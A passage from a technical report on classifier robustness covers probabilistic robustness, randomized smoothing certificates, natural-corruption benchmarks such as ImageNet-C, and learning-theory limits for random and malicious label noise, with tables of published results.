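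$$\text{risk}(\rho) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\Big[\Pr_{\delta}[h(x+\delta) \neq c(x)] > \rho\Big].$$

At $\rho = 1\%$, the first classifier has a risk of zero and the second has a risk of 1%. At $\rho = 0.5\%$, the first classifier's risk rises to 100%.

Setting $\rho = 0$ almost gives the worst case. It leaves out only errors with zero probability under the noise, such as an isolated point. If the noise covers the whole ball and the errors fill any volume, however small, $\rho = 0$ and the worst case are equivalent.

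### Why the cost jumps at zero

Robey and colleagues compare the two requirements on a problem with two Gaussian classes, each with variance 1 in every direction. The classifiers are linear, and the noise is uniform in a Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$. An input near a flat boundary fails on more than a share $\rho$ of its perturbations if it lies closer to the boundary than

$$v_\rho \approx \frac{\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{d}} \quad\text{for } 0 < \rho \le \tfrac12, \qquad v_0 = \varepsilon.$$

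The $\sqrt{d}$ appears because random noise is almost entirely parallel to the boundary. It disappears at $\rho = 0$ because the one perturbation that points straight at the boundary then counts too.

Suppose the classes are equally common, their centres are each 3 from the boundary, $\varepsilon = 2$ and $d = 3072$. The lowest risk for a linear classifier is $\Phi(v_\rho - 3)$:

| Tolerated failing share $\rho$ | Required distance $v_\rho$ | Lowest risk |
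|---|---|---|
| 50% (same as clean risk) | 0 | 0.13% |
| 1% | 0.084 | 0.18% |
| One in a million | 0.17 | 0.23% |
| 0 | 2 | 15.9% |

For any fixed positive $\rho$, the gap between this risk and the clean risk shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{d}$, but at $\rho = 0$ it doesn't shrink. Robey and colleagues call this a phase transition and prove a similar result for linear regression.

The jump is exact only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, $v_\rho$ rises continuously to $\varepsilon$ as $\rho$ falls, but it doesn't reach half of $\varepsilon$ until $\rho$ is below $10^{-190}$, so any tolerance close to the worst case is too small to test.

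Robustness to most perturbations, though it requires little loss of accuracy, therefore gives little protection against an adversary. At a tolerance of one in a million, an input can count as robust even though a well-chosen change less than a tenth as long as the radius would make the classifier err. Like the theorem of Sutton and colleagues, the result also depends on keeping the total length of the noise fixed as dimensions are added. If the noise in each feature is fixed instead, the loss of accuracy remains.

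### Whether a tolerance makes learning easier

Robey and colleagues also found problems where a tolerance reduces the number of training examples needed. For any threshold $\rho_0$ below one half, they constructed a class of rules that each err on tiny patches around certain points. The patches near any one input cover at most a share $\rho_0$ of its perturbations. A tolerance $\rho$ from $\rho_0$ to $1-\rho_0$ therefore allows these errors, and learning needs about as many examples as it does without noise. At $\rho = 0$, an error on any patch counts, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$.

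The saving is modest, because the logarithm is only about 20 even when $\rho_0$ is one in a million. The class also depends on $\rho_0$, so the theorem doesn't imply that a tolerance helps with every class of rules.

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, proved that requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all sometimes doesn't help. Even if a rule may err on a share $\rho$ of perturbations, for any $\rho$ below 1, a learner restricted to a class of rules can fail however much data it has, just as Montasser and colleagues found for the worst case. The construction gives every rule the same block of errors around each of certain points. This block takes up exactly the tolerated share $\rho$, so even a tiny extra patch of errors makes the rule fail.

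The difficulty comes from the sharp cutoff at $\rho$. Raman and colleagues proved that if the loss instead changes gradually with the share of perturbations the classifier gets wrong, any class with a finite VC dimension can be learned by choosing the rule with the lowest loss on the training data.

### Training for probabilistic robustness

A simple way to train for probabilistic robustness is to add random noise to the training images. Robey and colleagues instead draw 20 perturbations of each image and train on the average loss over the worst share of them, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). On CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, 88.6% of test images met the 1% tolerance with their method, compared with 79.2% for ordinary training and at most 82.9% for adversarial training. Their method's clean accuracy was 93.8%, but its accuracy under attack was 0.7%.

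Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *PRBench*, covering 229 models, 13 training methods, ten architectures and seven datasets. They measured clean accuracy, accuracy under four attacks, average probabilistic robustness and the share of images that meet a given tolerance. They conclude that adversarial training usually improves both adversarial and probabilistic robustness, while methods aimed at probabilistic robustness keep more clean accuracy but gain little against strong attacks.

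The table gives results for one CIFAR-10 architecture with uniform noise of up to 0.03 in each pixel value, or about 8/255. PGD training is the standard form of adversarial training, and KL-PGD is a variant that generates its attacks differently. AT-PR is a hybrid that attacks each image several times and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it. The last column is the benchmark's score multiplied by clean accuracy.

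| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Meets 1% tolerance, share of correctly labelled images | Meets 1% tolerance, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 98.1% | 85.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% |

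The ranking of training methods depends on which images are counted. *PRBench* scores probabilistic robustness only on images that the model labels correctly without noise, because a model that is consistently wrong is not robust. But Robey and colleagues' formula already counts a consistently wrong label as a failure, since it compares each prediction with the true label. Excluding the images that a model mislabels without noise removes the penalty for adversarial training's lower clean accuracy. Over all test images, training on random noise does best at this radius, and PGD training does worse than ordinary training.

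Adversarial training has a clearer advantage in heavier noise. With uniform noise of up to 0.12, four times the training radius, average accuracy over all test images is about 83% for KL-PGD, 80% for both PGD and a model trained on Gaussian noise, and 66% for the model trained on uniform noise. These results support the benchmark's suggestion that there may be little practical need for separate probabilistic training more than the results for light noise do.

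The CVaR model also shows why the choice of attack matters. It was 33% accurate under a common 20-step attack but 0% accurate under another attack of the same length, so the first attack missed errors that the second found.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) generates adversarial examples at random and gives less weight to those with the highest loss. Compared with PGD training of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, this raised average probabilistic robustness from 77.0% to 80.6% at the largest noise scale tested, but lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 45.8% to 32.5%.

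### Randomized smoothing

Stability under random noise can also provide a worst-case guarantee, but for a different classifier. Randomized smoothing starts with any base classifier $f$ and builds a smoothed classifier $g$. To label an image, $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ many times and returns the label that $f$ gives most often. If $f$ gives the most common label with probability $p > 1/2$, no change to the image shorter than

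$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in Euclidean length can alter the label that $g$ gives. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee of this kind. The general formula, which *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) sets out, also uses the probability $p_b$ of the second most common label:

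$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big).$$

Since $p_b$ is at most $1-p$, replacing it with $1-p$ gives the simpler and sometimes smaller radius.

The guarantee holds because moving the image only moves the centre of the noise. For a given $p$, a move of length $t$ lowers the probability of the original label most when the base classifier's correct region is a half-space and the centre moves straight toward its edge. Even then, the probability falls only to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - t/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $t < R$.

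The formula for the radius is the one Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error, with $p = 1-\mu$. Their estimate applies to the original network and requires a nearly flat boundary. The smoothing guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape, but it doesn't cover the base classifier, which may still have errors much closer to the image. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own smoothing method, which is unsuitable when the original model's exact output matters, as in a physics simulation.

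#### A worked example

If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the base classifier gives the same label to 99% of noisy copies, the radius is $R = 0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$. At 90% the radius is 0.64, and at 50% it is zero.

In practice nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the method uses a lower bound from a finite sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises only to 1.91. *LipNeXt* (2026) objects that sampling makes smoothing slow, with thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, and leaves a small chance of certifying an image that is not robust.

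The base classifier must also classify noisy images well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply if the base classifier was trained only on clean images, but that training it on noisy images lowers its accuracy on clean ones. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each colour value by about a third of a step on the 0–255 brightness scale.

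#### Limits in the maximum norm

The Euclidean guarantee of radius $R$ gives a maximum-norm guarantee of radius only $R/\sqrt{d}$, because a change of $\varepsilon$ in every value has length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. In the example with $R = 1.16$, this is about 5.3 brightness steps for a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.8 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

More noise would enlarge the radius but also obscure the image. Guaranteeing the usual radius of 8/255 with $p = 99\%$ would require a $\sigma$ of about 0.75 for CIFAR-10 and 5.2 for the larger image, even though pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

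Changing the type of noise doesn't solve this. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise distribution that guarantees a maximum-norm radius of $\varepsilon$ for every base classifier whose top label has a given lead over the second must have a standard deviation of at least order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ in 99% of the pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly finds that Gaussian noise gives essentially the best possible dependence on dimension.

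These limits apply to methods that use only how often the base classifier gives each label under one noise distribution. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes a method that also measures the classifier under a second noise distribution and can certify a Euclidean radius that grows like $\sqrt{d}$. That growth would keep the maximum-norm radius constant, but the theorem of Blum and colleagues rules it out for some base classifiers.

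Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, describe a limit on the Euclidean radius too, one that falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$. The formula for $R$ does not contain $d$, so such a fall must come from a smaller $\sigma$ or a lower $p$. Their remedy is to split each image into two smaller ones and smooth them separately. With an even split, the limit they give is about 2.8 times as high but falls at the same rate.

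### The answer depends on the noise distribution

Probabilistic robustness depends on the chosen noise distribution, and the usual choices can overstate it. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for an unfavourable distribution instead. They trained a small network to shape a mixture of Gaussians, drew coarse noise patterns from it and enlarged them to the size of the image, so that neighbouring pixels changed together. The table shows how often one CIFAR-10 network still gave the correct label when noise changed each pixel value by at most 16/255, counting only images it labelled correctly without noise.

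| Perturbation | Label still correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% |
| Learned distribution | 76.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0% |

The true minimum must be lower than the learned figure of 76.3%, which Wang and colleagues present as a conservative estimate. They got that figure with a distribution that could depend on both the image and its label, but when they let it depend on the label alone, the figure fell to 64.9%. The more flexible kind of distribution includes the simpler kind, so the search did not find the minimum. If the distribution may take any form, it can put all its probability on the worst perturbation, and the measure becomes adversarial robustness again.

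A classifier's score can also vary widely between realistic kinds of noise. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), the same pathology classifier scored 40% under motion blur and 77% under changes in colour saturation.

### Rare failures and repeated draws

It is hard to verify that only a small share of perturbations cause failures. To be 95% confident that this share is below $\rho$, we need about $3/\rho$ random perturbations without a failure, or three million for a tolerance of one in a million. Robey and colleagues used 100 perturbations per image, which is few even for a 1% tolerance. An image that fails on 2% of perturbations still has a 40% chance of passing at that tolerance, with at most one failure in 100.

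Wang and colleagues mention faster estimators that break a rare event into a series of more likely steps. Mu and Lim (2025) object in *Get Global Guarantees* that no finite sample can verify with certainty that a classifier meets the tolerance. A practical guarantee therefore needs a second parameter for the chance that the test is wrong, and the choice of tolerance still needs a justification.

That justification depends on how often the classifier will run, because repetition undoes a small failing share. If each draw fails independently with probability $\rho$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ draws is

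$$1 - (1-\rho)^n.$$

For $\rho = 10^{-6}$ and a million draws, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. A camera that records 30 frames a second reaches a million frames in just over nine hours. Real failures may cluster because consecutive frames resemble each other, which would lower this chance. But with unlimited independent draws, an error eventually occurs if the failing share is positive.

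For a million random draws to have only a 1% chance of including a failure, the failing share of perturbations must be about $10^{-8}$. In the Gaussian example above, this stricter tolerance raises the lowest risk only from 0.23% to 0.26%. Checking that a classifier meets the tolerance by simple random sampling would take about 300 million perturbations per image.

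## Blur, weather, sensor noise and other natural corruptions

The impossibility theorems show that most inputs are close to one that the classifier gets wrong. Fog makes a classifier fail only if the fog turns the image into one of those misclassified inputs. Classifiers often fail on images with fog, blur or sensor noise, but the theorems don't explain why.

### Whether the theorems apply to natural noise

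The theorems prove that most inputs have errors nearby, but not that errors are common there. In the earlier example, where inputs are Gaussian and the classifier errs whenever the first coordinate is above 2.33, a change of length 4.65 or less can cause an error on 99% of inputs. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each of 3,072 coordinates has a typical length of 5.54, which is larger, but it raises the error rate only from 1% to 1.03%.

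The theorems also assume that the change is the worst one for each input and classifier, while fog does not depend on the classifier. The lower bound that Schmidt's group proved on the number of training examples is a partial exception, because it needs only one fixed shift for each class. But those shifts move the classes towards each other, whereas fog changes photographs of cats in much the same way as it changes photographs of dogs.

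Nobody is searching for errors when corruptions are natural, so a defence that fails against attackers can still be useful. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already defeated, made networks' labels substantially more stable under common changes to an image. However, the failed defences that Ford's group tested gave no benefit in Gaussian noise.

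Many natural corruptions also vary in only a few ways. The strength of JPEG compression, for example, depends on a single quality setting. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* that testing five evenly spaced settings revealed nearly the full range of JPEG's effect on a model, while random sampling needed about 20 settings to do the same. Developers can therefore test the whole range of a known corruption and include it in training, which is impossible for adversarial changes in thousands of dimensions.

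The theorems do not imply that classifiers must fail on natural noise, but such failures may still be common. Developers cannot train a classifier on a corruption they haven't thought of, and a classifier with good average accuracy can still do very poorly at one corruption setting.

### ImageNet-C

The 2019 benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, called ImageNet-C, is the standard one for natural corruptions. Its 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, fall into four groups:

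- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, impulse noise and shot noise, which arises because light arrives in discrete particles.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The benchmark has four extra corruptions, one for each group, and some studies use all 19. Its rules allow training on other distortions but discourage training on the test corruptions, because it is meant to measure robustness to corruptions absent from the training data.

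The main score compares a model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is calculated by dividing a classifier's error on each of the 15 corruptions by AlexNet's error on the same corruption, then averaging the results. It is expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others.

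ResNet-50, a later network, has an mCE of 76.7. Its error rate is 45% lower than AlexNet's on clean images (23.9% compared with 43.5%) but only about 23% lower on corrupted images. By a second score, which measures how far the error rate rises above its clean level, networks had become no more robust between AlexNet and ResNet.

Some of the errors are not the classifier's fault. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity because the corruption often obscures the object.

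### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer architectures and training methods have lowered the error rates considerably. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that keeps the half of a network's internal units whose output changes least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the other half with altered copies of the stable ones. The table gives the mCE of several networks on ImageNet-C and two later benchmarks. ImageNet-C̄ has ten new kinds of distortion, and ImageNet-3DCC has corruptions that take a scene's three-dimensional shape into account.

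| Network and training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| ResNet-50, modern training and the new method | 79.5% | 61.5 | 65.0 | 60.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 84.0% | 53.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 |

With the new method, ConvNeXt-base reached an mCE of 50.7 on ImageNet-C, about half of AlexNet's error rate. Its clean accuracy fell to 82.9%.

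Accuracy is higher on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, reached 93.54%, which they report as the state of the art, and 74.9% on the harder CIFAR-100-C. They added AI-generated images to the training data and repainted some of the images in the style of paintings, which replaces an object's texture but keeps its shape. Repainting made the generated images much worse by a standard measure of image quality, but networks trained on them still did better. On CIFAR-100, accuracy and robustness were highest when 40 to 50% of the generated images were repainted.

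Random noise is a simpler addition to the training data. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, alternate several passes through clean images with one pass through noisy ones. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average loss $L$ on noisy copies of an image $x$ is approximately

$$L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

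The second term penalises networks whose loss curves sharply upwards around the training images. The method improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Some of the gain on ImageNet-C may be specific to the benchmark, because training used Gaussian and impulse noise, which are also among its test corruptions.

#### Six foundation models

A vision foundation model turns an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use for many tasks. Liu and colleagues tested four versions of CLIP and two of Meta's DINOv2 under nine common corruptions, at settings meant to reflect realistic image editing. The table shows the average accuracy lost by two ImageNet classifiers, one using CLIP and the other DINOv2. On clean images, the CLIP classifier was 68.4% accurate without training on labelled ImageNet images, and the DINOv2 classifier was 86.6% accurate.

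| Corruption | CLIP, points lost | DINOv2, points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Frosted-glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The output of larger CLIP models generally changed more under corruption than that of smaller ones, while the output of the larger DINOv2 model changed less. Fine-tuning a CLIP model to give nearly the same output for compressed and uncompressed copies of an image made it more stable and hardly affected its accuracy on clean images.

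#### The effect of training data and model size

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their six groups of tests included ImageNet-C, random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the image, and objects pasted onto new backgrounds. They call all of these tests attacks, but the tests apply preset changes and do not search for each model's errors, so in this report's terms they measure corruption robustness.

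The failure rate is the share of correctly labelled images that a model gets wrong after the change. On average, it was 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training data, and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in model size. Larger models usually train on more data, so the researchers also estimated the two effects together. This reduced the effect of data to 0.5 points, but the effect of model size only to 12.5 points.

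The choice of training images may matter more than their number. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher failure rates.

### Corruptions that were not in the training data

Training on one corruption often does not help with another, even a similar one. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories. Each network was more accurate than people on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, although the two look alike to people.

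Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Two further networks were each trained on eight conditions that left out one of the two kinds of noise. They did well on the conditions they were trained on, but their accuracy on the missing noise was 11 to 14%. Guessing would give about 6% accuracy, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

Light JPEG compression can undo most of the benefit of training on noise, even though people can hardly see the difference it makes. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and tested it at the highest noise severity in ImageNet-C. It was 57% accurate on uncompressed images but only 10% accurate on the published version of the test, whose images are lightly compressed JPEG files. Averaged over all five severities, noise training raised accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% without compression,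 but only from 36.6% to 40.3% with it.

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10-C̄ and ImageNet-C̄ to test transfer of this kind. Each has ten new distortions, such as checkerboards, sparkles and coarse random patterns. CIFAR-10-C̄ also has ripples and colour fringes like those a poor lens produces.

The first table shows that some improvements on ImageNet-C carry over to ImageNet-C̄ much better than others. Modern training lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 10.2 points on the older corruptions in ImageNet-C and by 13.3 on the newer ones in ImageNet-C̄. Yang and colleagues' 2026 method then lowered it by another 5.0 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on ImageNet-C̄. When they added the method to AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, the ImageNet-C score improved from 72.8 to 68.1, but the ImageNet-C̄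 score worsened slightly, from 74.8 to 75.4.

Transfer can also depend on which property of a corruption changes. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The models were robust to patterns with different shapes, rotations and opacities, but not to patterns with new colours.

### Where noise training and adversarial training help or hurt

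Ford and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training and training on images with added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
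| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training and noise training each raised average accuracy by nearly five points, mostly through large gains on noise and frosted-glass blur, but both made the network much less accurate in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training, 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with noise training. Training on noise of up to 0.4 lowered the overall average to 74.7%, below the ordinary network's.

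#### The explanation by spatial frequency

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, use spatial frequency to explain much of this pattern. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for gradual changes and high frequencies for edges and fine texture. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, so Gaussian noise, which is spread evenly over all frequencies, affects fine detail most. Fog and low contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

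Networks can use both low and high spatial frequencies to classify images. One network trained and tested on ImageNet photographs with only their highest frequencies left was over 50% accurate, although people could barely see anything in the pictures. Noise training and adversarial training both make a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, so corruptions that alter low frequencies do more damage.

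Yin's group tested this by adding noise of a fixed length in different frequency bands. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, but the other two did far better in high-frequency noise.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. The researchers also trained a network on random noise that had the same typical strength as fog at every frequency. If frequency were all that mattered, this should have helped in fog, but accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes such failures to random low-frequency changes, which destroy the normal statistics of natural images.

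AutoAugment applies a more varied mixture of simple image edits, which its designers tuned only for clean accuracy. It improved accuracy on nearly all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions and had the best overall result in the comparison.

### Worst settings and selection without an adversary

Average accuracy can hide a sharp drop at high severity. In the study by Liu's group, contrast changes lowered the CLIP classifier's accuracy by only 1.1 points. But *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a CLIP model was only 17.6% accurate on ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, 13.0% on Gaussian noise and 25.7% on average. The two studies probably used different severities and versions of CLIP.

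Zimmerli's group measured how error rates change with severity on ImageNet-C. The most robust CLIP model they tested at one size misclassified 5.4% of images at the lowest severity and 29.6% at the highest. A model of the same size trained on different data misclassified 10.4% and 51.6%. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text under 49 corruptions, therefore reports the worst drop in accuracy and the rate of severe failures as well as the mCE.

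The choice of corruption can matter as much as its severity. Yin and colleagues found wave patterns that raised error rates on ImageNet above 90% but left the pictures recognisable. In Zimmerli's study, one geometric pattern at its heaviest setting reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to 26% accuracy on a ten-category task, compared with 87% for a DINOv2 model and over 93% for six people. The same pattern tended to be the worst for a family of related models, so an attacker would need to know only the family to choose it. A natural pattern that makes one model fail may also make related models fail.

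Ordinary use can also select for a classifier's errors, even when nobody is searching for them. Suppose a wildlife camera sends an alert whenever its classifier reports a wolf. If wolves appear in one frame in 100,000 and the classifier mistakes 0.1% of the other frames for wolves, about 99% of the alerts will be false.

Real corruptions also persist. A camera in fog, for example, records fog in every frame. This makes failures cluster, but it also gives a model time to adapt. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an argument that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications because it treats every corruption as completely new, even when the model encounters it repeatedly. The gains from adaptation can be small, though. The 2026 prototype method raised CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.7% to 26.3%.

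### Which corruptions are under control

Training on a known kind of noise works well, though not perfectly. The ImageNet network that Ford and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise of up to 0.4 was 65.2% accurate on noisy images. Its accuracy on clean images was 74.2%, 1.7 points below an ordinary network's. Large general-purpose models lose little accuracy under mild changes in brightness, contrast or compression, even without special training. Blur and frost are harder for them, and severe or unfamiliar corruptions still cause many failures.

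No theorem requires most of these failures. Geirhos and colleagues found that people who saw each picture for only a fifth of a second were more robust than standard networks to nearly all the distortions tested. Specialised networks then beat people on the same distortions, so the pictures still contained enough information to identify the objects. One network could learn eight conditions at once, which suggests that the main difficulty is transfer to new corruptions rather than a conflict between known ones. Some errors at the highest severities are unavoidable, but only because the corruption hides the object, and people would make them too.

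## Adversarial and random errors in the training data

A classifier can also inherit errors from the examples it learns from. An annotator may click the wrong label, or someone may slip misleading examples into the data on purpose. For errors of this kind, theorists can say exactly how much more damage an adversary does than chance. They use four standard models:

- **Random flips:** every label has the same probability η of being wrong, independently of the others.
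- **Massart noise:** the probability of a wrong label varies from example to example but never exceeds a cap η, which is below one half.
- **Adversarial label noise:** an adversary picks a share η of the examples and changes their labels.
- **Malicious noise:** each example has a probability η of falling into an adversary's hands, and the adversary can replace both the input and the label with anything.

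Here ε is the target error rate, not a perturbation radius. The learner receives only the corrupted examples, but its classifier has to predict the true labels of clean inputs.

### Why random flips average out

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, showed that a learner can tolerate random flips at any rate below one half. Suppose a candidate rule has clean risk $r$. It disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and the label is flipped. Its disagreement rate is therefore

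$$r(1-\eta) + (1-r)\eta = \eta + r(1-2\eta).$$

The true rule disagrees with a share $\eta$ of the labels, while any rule with a risk of at least $\varepsilon$ disagrees with a share of at least $\eta + \varepsilon(1-2\eta)$. With enough examples, the rule with the fewest disagreements has a risk below $\varepsilon$.

At a flip rate of 40% and a target error of 5%, the learner has to distinguish a disagreement rate of 40% from one of 41%. By Angluin and Laird's argument, about 380,000 examples are enough to choose among a million rules with 99% confidence, compared with about 370 without noise. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information, so the difference in disagreement rates disappears.

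Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take too much computation, but many algorithms don't need to find it. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021) note in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that any statistical-query algorithm can be adapted to random label flips. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, flipping each with probability $\eta$ multiplies the average product of the label and any function of the input by exactly $1-2\eta$, and the learner can correct for that.

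### The limit for malicious errors

An adversary can put all the errors where they do the most harm. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee a risk below ε once the malicious rate reaches

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For a target of 5%, this is about 4.8%. The proof constructs two true rules that lead to the same corrupted data.

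In a simplified version, suppose two rules disagree only on a single image, which makes up 5% of clean inputs. The first rule labels it "cat" and the second labels it "dog". Among 1,000 clean examples, about 50 show this image. If the first rule is true, all of these are labelled "cat", and the adversary adds 50 copies labelled "dog". If the second rule is true, they are all labelled "dog", and the adversary adds 50 copies labelled "cat".

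Either way, the learner gets 1,050 examples, in which the image appears 50 times with each label. Whichever label its classifier gives the image is wrong under one of the two rules, and under that rule the risk is 5%. The adversary controlled 50 of the 1,050 examples, or 4.8%. Random flips at the same rate would change only two or three of the 50 correct labels.

In general, the adversary needs as many false copies as there are true ones, so $\eta = (1-\eta)\varepsilon$, which gives the limit $\eta = \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. More data does not help, because the proportions stay the same. The limit is correct up to a constant factor. Kearns and Li proved that if the malicious rate is below $\varepsilon/4$ and the sample is large enough, any rule that nearly minimizes disagreements with the sample has a risk below $\varepsilon$.

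Learning requires more examples as the malicious noise rate approaches the limit. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* that if the rate is Δ below the limit, learning a class with VC dimension $v$ requires at least about $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + v/\Delta$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Learning from only one class lowers the limit much further. For rules that are true only when certain bits have certain values, Kearns and Li proved that a learner with only positive examples can tolerate a rate of errors in the training data of less than $\varepsilon/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of bits. With 101 bits and a target error $\varepsilon$ of 5%, the rate must be below 0.05%. The bound holds even for random errors, so a learner needs examples of both classes to average them out.

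#### Classifiers that toss a coin

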